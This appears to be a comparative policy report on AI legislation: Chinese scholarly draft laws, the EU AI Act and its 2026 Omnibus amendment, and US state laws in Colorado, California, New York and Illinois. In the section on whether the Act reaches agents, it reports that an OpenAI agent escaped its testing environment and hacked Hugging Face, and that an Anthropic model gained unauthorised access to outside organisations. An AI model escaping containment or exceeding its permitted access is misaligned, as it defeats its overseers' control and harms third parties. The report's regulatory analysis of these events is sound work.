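Supporters of a single law point first to how ministries divide the work. Each ministry traditionally writes rules for its own field, and Procuratorate Daily argues that this leaves gaps when an AI risk crosses several fields. Liu Yanhong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, wants legislation to cover the whole chain from training data through algorithms to content. Drafting one law could at least make the ministries settle who is responsible for what.

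Some evidence suggests that the rules overlap. The chatbot measures and the deepfake rules, for example, differ in scope. Clear cases where obeying one AI rule means breaking another are harder to find, so "conflicting duties" probably overstates the usual problem.

Rivalry between ministries is plausible too, but the evidence for it is indirect. The planning agency, which joined work on the chatbot rules between the strict draft and the softer final text, has now made the most prominent announcements about a national law. A law it shaped might emphasize computing power and data supply more than one from the CAC, whose main experience is in controlling content. A comprehensive law wouldn't end this competition, because the ministries would first compete over the draft.

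Rights and liability are stronger reasons to involve the legislature. In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's image generator would produce demeaning pictures of soldiers on request. Internet platforms used to escape responsibility in such cases by arguing that their technology was neutral. Pan Jingui, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that this defence does not suit generative AI, since developers shape the output when they choose training data, design the model and filter its answers. Zeng would ask who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could have foreseen the harm. The answers may be different companies when one firm supplies a model and another builds the app. The CAC can require both firms to file, but it cannot write a new law dividing damages between them.

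Li Shiliang, a delegate to the National People's Congress who heads the lawyers' association in Sichuan, wants tougher legal responsibility for those who develop and control AI. Li has also urged the Congress to make steady progress on AI legislation while regulators continue to gain experience. Many supporters of a law are similarly cautious. Procuratorate Daily reports an early consensus among scholars that China should not try to write an all-embracing law in one step.

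Much of the case for a single law is an argument for giving AI rules higher legal rank. Zhi, who wants narrow rules first, also proposes raising the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher level of law when the time is right. Pi and colleagues found that the testing and consultations in the CAC's procedure for large models have no explicit legal basis, and higher-level rules would help with that. The State Council could issue them in a regulation on filing alone, without one law for all of AI. The legislature could likewise deal with training data by amending the copyright law, which Zeng suggests along with guidance from the courts.

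A single law has a clearer advantage in dealing with duplication, because someone has to look at all the procedures together before merging any. Yao notes that clear rules can encourage innovation, because companies waste less effort when they know what officials will allow. This supports the case for a single law, since a small company that has to work out which of five rules apply to its app gets little of that benefit, however precise each rule is.

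### Three drafts by scholars

Legal scholars have published their own proposals for an AI law before the government has released a text. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its proposal in March 2024. A third proposal, from Nanjing University, followed on 9 April 2026.

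| | Academy of Social Sciences | University of Political Science and Law | Nanjing University |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | August 2023 | March 2024 | April 2026 |
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
| Type of law | Comprehensive statute | Comprehensive statute | Short basic law |
| Strictest controls | Licences for systems on a "negative list" | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Bans on some uses and a high-risk category |
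| Where the detail belongs | Largely in the law | Largely in the law | In later laws and agency rules |

The academy's draft would create a national AI authority. The authority would keep a "negative list" of risky products and services, which a company could develop or offer only with a licence. Other systems would need only a filing. This would give the CAC's existing mix of filing and approval a clear legal form. Officials could make the law much stricter by adding to the list.

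Zhang's group placed its heaviest duties on "critical AI", which covers systems in critical infrastructure, systems that strongly affect people's rights, and foundation models above a certain size. The group also proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works without permission under certain conditions, which would resolve the publisher's question in the developer's favour.

Zhang nevertheless defends narrow rules. Zhang (2026) suggests in *Progressive AI regulation* that regulators may need a "unified grand design" less than the ability to react to new risks and refine their tools. Zhang describes China's rules as responses to visible problems, with each rule building on the last, and as part of a transition to a more comprehensive, higher-level legal framework. On this view, Zhang and people like Zhi disagree mainly about when to write the law. The account fits the registry and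 the labels well, but it makes the process look tidier than it was, because the CAC wrote its strictest chatbot clauses without relying on experience and then removed them.

### The 13-page alternative

The Nanjing draft offers a third option besides a long statute or continued agency rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued in 2025 for a basic law and three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The draft is that basic law. It states principles, powers and rights, and by design leaves the details to later rules, as Concordia AI explains.

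The draft is only thirteen pages long, but it bans AI uses that involve terrorism, serious violations of dignity, the manipulation of minors, or unlawful discrimination or surveillance on a large scale. Its high-risk category includes critical infrastructure, courts, education, employment, finance and healthcare. It also divides duties among developers, providers, deployers and users, gives rights to people affected by AI, and limits how the state may use AI. The CAC's rules deal mainly with companies, so the limits on the state would be a significant addition.

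Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Under the Nanjing draft, the software would count as high-risk because it concerns employment, and rejected applicants would have rights under a national law. But the company might have to wait for a ministry to specify how to test the software for bias. If changes in technology made a different test necessary, the ministry could revise its rule without asking the Standing Committee to amend the basic law.

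This arrangement would solve the problem of weak rank and keep much of the speed of agency rules, but it would do less to reduce duplication. If the CAC, the industry ministry and the employment authorities each wrote their own details for the hiring software, the company could face the same three procedures as well as a basic law. To prevent this, the drafters would have to give one body the power to merge the procedures, which is the decision ministries are most likely to resist.

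Even a new basic law would reuse concepts from earlier rules. The Nanjing draft's high-risk category includes systems capable of "social mobilization" or "deep synthesis" that could create systemic risk. Both phrases already appear in the CAC's rules, and they would be much harder to change in a national law.

A fourth proposal, which Zhejiang University released in October 2026, addresses industry's complaints more directly. Scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026) that it tries to reduce duplicate compliance, pre-launch procedures and the burden on smaller companies, while protecting users' rights.

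The planning agency has not said whether it favours any of these texts. Wang's "foundational" law, accompanied by separate legislation, sounds closer to the Nanjing plan than to a single 30-page statute. But Chen would divide the separate laws into risk, innovation and government use, whereas Wang divided them into data, computing power, algorithms and applications, which resembles how Chinese agencies already write their rules.

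## The EU AI Act and the models it did not foresee

The European Union already has the kind of comprehensive AI law that Chinese officials are still planning. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, published its first version of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The final Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties on high-risk AI won't begin until December 2027. The 2021 drafters assumed that a company would sell an AI system for a particular task, such as ranking job applicants. That assumption failed for models that can do thousands of tasks, and legislators argued for two years about what to do with them.

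### A product-safety law for software

The Act's levels of risk date from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The proposal banned a few uses, such as scoring people's trustworthiness for public authorities. Companies could sell "high-risk" systems only if the systems met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Chatbot providers mainly had to make clear that users were dealing with a machine.

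A system could be high-risk if it helped keep a product safe and that product already needed an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. It could also be high-risk if the law's third annex, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit and policing, listed its use. Both routes depended on the system's "intended purpose", the use that its provider specifies. A program that grades texts would be high-risk if its maker sold it for marking exams, but almost unregulated if sold for sorting a company's post.

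The Commission took this test and much else from product-safety law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product laws. Under that template, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. The manufacturer can sometimes do this alone, but in other cases it needs an independent testing organisation, called a notified body. Authorities presume that a product complies if it follows the official technical standards. National inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, can later take unsafe products off the market.

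Other parts of the proposal also reused earlier material. The bans on manipulative AI resembled a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought they would add little to it. The requirements for high-risk systems came from ethics guidelines that more than 350 organisations had tested. The Act, the usual example of a comprehensive statute, was therefore assembled from older tools, much like China's narrow rules.

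Reusing the template meant the Commission didn't have to invent a new system of supervision, but the template relied on the work of other bodies. Standards committees had to turn words like "accuracy" into tests, notified bodies needed staff who understood machine learning, and every member state needed an authority. The Commission estimated that national supervision would take between one and 25 full-time employees per country, and acknowledged that notified bodies would have to build up their capacity gradually.

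### Systems without an intended purpose

The European Commission described its proposal as "future-proof". It wrote a broad definition of AI and put the list of AI techniques in an annex that it could update. This prepared the law for new ways of building AI, but not for a system that isn't built for any particular use. A general chatbot can polish a CV, explain a prescription or rank job applicants. If its provider sells it only as an assistant, its intended purpose is not on the high-risk list.

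Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed a version of this problem in 2021. The ban on manipulative AI applied only to systems intended for manipulation, and few vendors would admit to that intent. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it.

Governments first tried to leave general-purpose AI systems out of the Act. In November 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes Slovenia's proposal that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under this text, a company could sell such a system without falling under the Act unless the system became part of a high-risk application. The Council of the EU (2021) invited governments to discuss the text on 30 November, exactly a year before OpenAI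 released ChatGPT.

The exclusion followed logically from the 2021 proposal, but it put the whole burden on the company that adapted a general system for a risky use, even though that company might know very little about how the system worked. After France took over the chair in 2022, it proposed covering general-purpose systems that could serve as high-risk ones and giving their providers some of the same duties, as described in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

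ChatGPT therefore only partly surprised European legislators. They had been negotiating over general-purpose AI for a year, but they still regarded it as a component that might end up in a risky product, and had no rules for dangers that come from the model itself.

EU governments agreed on a common position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, they left the Commission to adapt the duties on general-purpose systems later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and set requirements for "foundation models" directly. A negotiating note from the Council of the EU later that year presented both texts as attempts to share responsibility more fairly among the companies involved.

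In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France, which had added general-purpose AI to the draft law 18 months earlier, now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise that December. The final Act was signed on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Duties for models, and the 10²⁵ threshold

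The final Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is the product that someone builds around it, such as a chatbot. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The chapter on these models gives their providers duties that don't depend on a model's intended purpose or how anyone uses it.

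Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

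A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model is just above the threshold. With half as many parameters and the same data, it would be below the threshold, at 6 × 10²⁴.

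The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure danger. But a developer with better data or methods can train an equally capable model with less computing power, and the number leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

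Under the Act, a provider can argue that its model is above the threshold but poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold, which makes it easier to correct than most of the Act, provided the Commission notices that it has stopped working.

### A chatbot and a hiring tool

A company might offer a general chatbot in Europe, and a staffing agency might build a tool on the same model to rank job applicants.

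Under the 2021 proposal, the chatbot company would have had to do very little beyond telling users that they were talking to a machine. The agency's tool would have been high-risk because employment is on the list. The agency would have had to document how the AI worked and show that the training data was suitable. But only the chatbot company knew what the data contained, and the proposal did not clearly oblige it to tell the agency.

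Under the final Act, the chatbot company has to explain the model's abilities and limits to the agency, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also look for large-scale dangers unrelated to hiring, such as help with cyberattacks. The agency still has the high-risk duties for its own tool, but they don't start until December 2027.

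The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, clarified this relationship. The agency and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the agency needs, and the amended rules now list AI models among the things this agreement covers. If the agency turns the finished chatbot into a high-risk system instead of adapting the underlying model, the chatbot company must normally help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore shift much of the burden back to the agency.

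### Ways to update the Act

The Act has several built-in ways to adapt. The most direct is the delegated act, by which the Commission changes specified parts of the law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission can use a delegated act to add a high-risk use, but only in a field the Act already lists as high-risk, and it cannot use one to ban anything.

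| Method | What it is for | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | Changing the high-risk list or the computing threshold | Apparently neither changed |
| Code of practice | Showing model providers how to comply | Finished in July 2025 after about nine months, two months late |
| Technical standards | Turning the high-risk requirements into tests | Requested in May 2023 for April 2025; still delayed in July 2026 |
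| Sandboxes | Letting companies test AI under supervision | National deadline moved from August 2026 to August 2027 |
| Yearly review | Checking the high-risk list and the bans | Two bans added in 2026, by a new law |

The code of practice has worked best so far. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A code is far easier to revise than a statute but has little legal force. The Commission originally had the power to make a code binding across the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect, and left the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

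Standards have been the weakest part of the Act. They were delayed because European standards committees work by consensus and had to write tests that would suit both hiring software and medical devices. The delay was especially damaging because the Act follows the product-safety template, under which a company without a standard can't easily know whether its product complies.

The new bans show that the EU can also amend the Act fairly quickly. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The EU cites the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the package of amendments that contains them.

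These bans also improve on the 2021 design. They cover systems built to make such images, as well as systems where the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A vendor therefore can't escape the bans by calling its image generator a general-purpose tool, a loophole that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had found in the ban on manipulation. The manipulation ban keeps its own wording, and the amendment doesn't mention the earlier criticism, so the connection is only an inference. Even so, the change is one of the better signs that European drafters have learned something about general-purpose AI.

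### Why the high-risk duties moved

The amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of a larger package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The European Union states openly in the official text that it delayed the start because standards were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment systems, and complying had become more burdensome than expected. Starting on time would have added costs that keeping the original date did not justify.

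The start date for duties covering uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gave the staffing agency in the example 16 more months. The start date for duties covering AI inside products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which gave the makers of those devices 12 more months.

The Commission wanted to link the new start date to the readiness of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The amendment only directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time".

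The delay will also permanently exempt more systems. The high-risk duties generally won't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the amendment, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A company can therefore keep selling an old design without meeting the new requirements, and has a reason not to improve it. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

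Some of the other changes make better use of existing capacity. Notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them now and have until January 2028 to apply for a separate designation. A testing organisation that works under several laws can apply once for all of them. Because the AI Act overlapped with the machinery safety law, the EU moved part of its comprehensive statute back into a vertical rule. Machinery now falls mainly under that law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements by August 2028.

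### Correction or retreat

The Omnibus can be read as a correction, because late standards and missing authorities had made it hard for even a willing company to comply. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place, added two bans and gave the Commission stronger powers over AI products. The National Law Review warns companies against seeing the amendment as a broad pause.

The delay can also be read as a retreat. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, insisted that month that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. By then the deadline for the standards had passed, so the Commission had known for months that they were late.

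The delay only partly meets the stricter test of learning. The EU learned about timetables and staffing from the failure of its preparations, but it has not learned whether the high-risk duties protect anyone, because no company has yet had to follow them.

The duty on "AI literacy" is a better test because it had applied since February 2025. It required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The amendment requires only measures to support that understanding. The European Union says that companies had found the old duty unsuitable and that it burdened small firms in particular. The change was therefore based on experience with a rule in force, but mainly the experience of those who had to comply, and the official text contains no evidence of whether their staff had learned anything.

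Both readings are probably right about different parts of the amendment. Late standards made some delay almost unavoidable, but they don't explain the weaker literacy duty or the lighter requirements for mid-sized companies. Political pressure for simpler rules explains those better. The two causes are hard to separate completely because industry experts do much of the work on standards committees.

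### The AI Office's staff and powers

The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models and coordinate the rest of the Act. In 2025 it had more than 125 employees, but many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for enforcement and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It does not specify how many staff, and it leaves funding to the normal EU budget.

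In 2026 the AI Office began supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise the rest, including exceptions such as AI in critical infrastructure, courts and policing. In the earlier example, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot and a national authority would supervise the staffing agency's tool, though both run on the same model.

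The office's powers over these systems come largely from a 2019 regulation on product inspections. It can demand documents, enter business premises, copy records and order companies to explain their AI. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. To supplement its staff, it can appoint outside experts and borrow investigators from national authorities. It can also recover its costs from companies that broke the rules.

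The Commission's powers over the models began on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The latter went especially to companies that had avoided voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. Italy's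 privacy regulator had acted against ChatGPT more than three years earlier under an older law.

Three weeks is fast for a new regulator. The year of talks before August probably helped, because officials already knew which companies had cooperated. But a request for information is the easiest step in enforcement, and the office has apparently not fined any model provider yet. Judging the answers will be harder, because it takes people who can tell a good safety evaluation from a superficial one.

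### Whether the Act reaches agents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Regnier said on 11 September that providers had to get their advanced models under control. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

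The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Lawyers disagree on this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

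The Act's text supports both sides. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that an agent in a closed test was outside the law. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition badly because nobody intended it. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that requirement would mean little if every accident before release were exempt.

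The Commission's case is much stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, because the duties on the model would then clearly apply. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU.

The Act covers the agents that companies sell to the public, because its definition of an AI system includes autonomous ones. The developer of a large model must also consider what agents built on it could do. But the high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that reads its owner's email and spends the owner's money usually isn't, even though it could do a lot of damage.

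*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing policies often don't directly address who gives an agent its authority, who monitors it and who can step in. The Omnibus could have added such rules to the Act, but it mentions "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is qualified to assess. Agents share a code with all other emerging technologies that the list does not cover elsewhere.

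## US states: Colorado's broad law and the narrower laws on frontier developers

On 17 May 2024, four weeks before the EU signed its AI Act, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a state law with a similar aim. It covered AI in fields from hiring to health care. Colorado first postponed the law and then cut it back, as the EU did with its own. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

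### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI that made a "consequential decision" about someone or was a substantial factor in one. These were decisions on education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability.

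"Reasonable care" is vague, so the law listed tasks that companies could complete to show it. A court would then presume that a company had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. For example, a staffing agency that used AI to rank job applicants would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment every year and after each major change, and a yearly check for discrimination. It would also have had to tell applicants about the AI in advance, give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. If it found that its AI had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

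Much of Colorado's law reused existing tools. The risk programme could follow a framework that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published. The attorney general would enforce the law as part of the state's Consumer Protection Act.

Polis had doubts from the start and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, the National Law Review reports. In August 2025 they delayed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. They then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026.

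### What survived the rewriting

The table compares the 2024 text with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Any that processes personal data and "materially influences" one |
| Fields | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services |
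| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, limits, data and tests for bias | Uses, limits, data and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
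| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the AI's part in them | The decision and the AI's part in it, within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Fixing a breach | A defence for companies that found and corrected it | 60 days to fix it, until 2030, unless the breach was knowing or repeated |

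The rewrite kept most of individuals' rights but dropped most of the duties to look for discrimination. The agency must tell a rejected applicant what role the AI played in the decision, but it no longer has to give the main reasons for the decision. It may also never have tested whether the tool treats older applicants unfairly.

The new law requires human review where it is "commercially reasonable", rather than where it is "technically feasible" as in the 2024 law. This gives a company more room to refuse, since a review can be possible but expensive. But the new law is stricter about the review itself, which the 2024 law barely described. The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, be able to overrule the decision and not simply accept the AI's output.

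Legislators also moved one duty into a separate law, in effect replacing one broad statute with two narrower ones. The 2024 law required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. The rewrite omits this duty, but a second law from the same session applies it to chatbot operators and adds protections for minors and procedures for users who mention suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

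Colorado, like the EU, had difficulty fitting general chatbots into its law. The new law exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A developer can therefore stay outside the law largely through its own terms of use. A recruiter who pastes CVs into such a chatbot probably can't rely on the exemption, because it no longer applies if "a person" intends to use the tool for a consequential decision, as the recruiter does.

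### What is in force now

The 2026 law postpones nearly all of its provisions, including the repeal of the 2024 law, until 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties began on 30 June 2026 and remain law for a few more weeks, but nobody enforces them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented", and LawFuel reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, does not intend to enforce either version until the state has finished writing detailed rules.

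Weiser must adopt those rules by 1 January 2027, the day the new duties start. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding. That is true, but companies have known about most of these duties in some form since 2024.

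Weiser's office has little capacity for this work. Legislators gave it $46,190 for the year to carry out the new law, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is less than half the minimum staff that the European Commission expected any EU country to need for the AI Act. The office can draw on its existing consumer protection staff, but enforcement of a law that covers hiring, lending and insurance across a state will probably depend heavily on complaints.

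From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought, how many companies got time to fix a breach, and how many failed to fix it. This requirement should produce better evidence than most AI laws do, and legislators could use the figures to decide whether to renew the 60-day grace period when it expires in 2030.

### Why Colorado changed course

Colorado's rewrite of its law can't count as learning from experience, because the state had never enforced the duties it removed. Nobody knows whether impact assessments would have found discrimination or only created paperwork.

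A simple political reversal doesn't explain the rewrite either. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws. The House passed the 2024 law by 41 votes to 22 and the rewrite by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the first law "was pretty aggressive" and that its author was perhaps ahead of the time. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to a bipartisan committee set up amid concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws.

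A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to stop the 2024 law added pressure in the final weeks, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April 2026. Three days later, a judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state to put the dispute on hold until after the rulemaking, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators had been working on a revision long before the suit, so it probably affected the timing more than the idea.

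The consumer advocacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, criticises the new law for exempting many of the businesses most likely to use AI for these decisions and for giving individuals no right to sue. The law does largely exempt hospitals and other health organisations, except in their treatment of employees and job applicants, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow an older state law on algorithms. The exemption for insurers is easier to defend because a narrow rule already covers them.

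### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for a report. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
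|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | Dropped |
| Dangerous models | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Dropped |
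| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same, for large developers |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Cloud computing companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
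| Public computing cluster, CalCompute | Planned | Planned |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements and dropped most of the safety standards. A developer must still publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The shutdown duty could therefore return if a company promised in its framework to be able to switch its models off. But that promise is voluntary, and a careful company that promises more takes on more legal risk.

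The expert report is the best-documented reason for the change. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and called the bill much narrower than SB 1047. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener amended the bill within weeks of its release. This is learning in Hall's broad sense because new information changed the policy, but the lesson didn't come from a rule in operation, since SB 1047 never became law.

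Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain the change less well. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, and it applies its heaviest duties only to rich companies. Newsom accepted a similar threshold once the duties were lighter.

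Legislators also removed a requirement for annual independent audits before the bill reached the governor. A version from August 2025 still included it, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of its own bill. New York's bill resembled SB 1047 more closely than California's did. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it covered models that required more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

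Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law.

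Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third law built on "the same core regulatory template".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
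| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Largest fines | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

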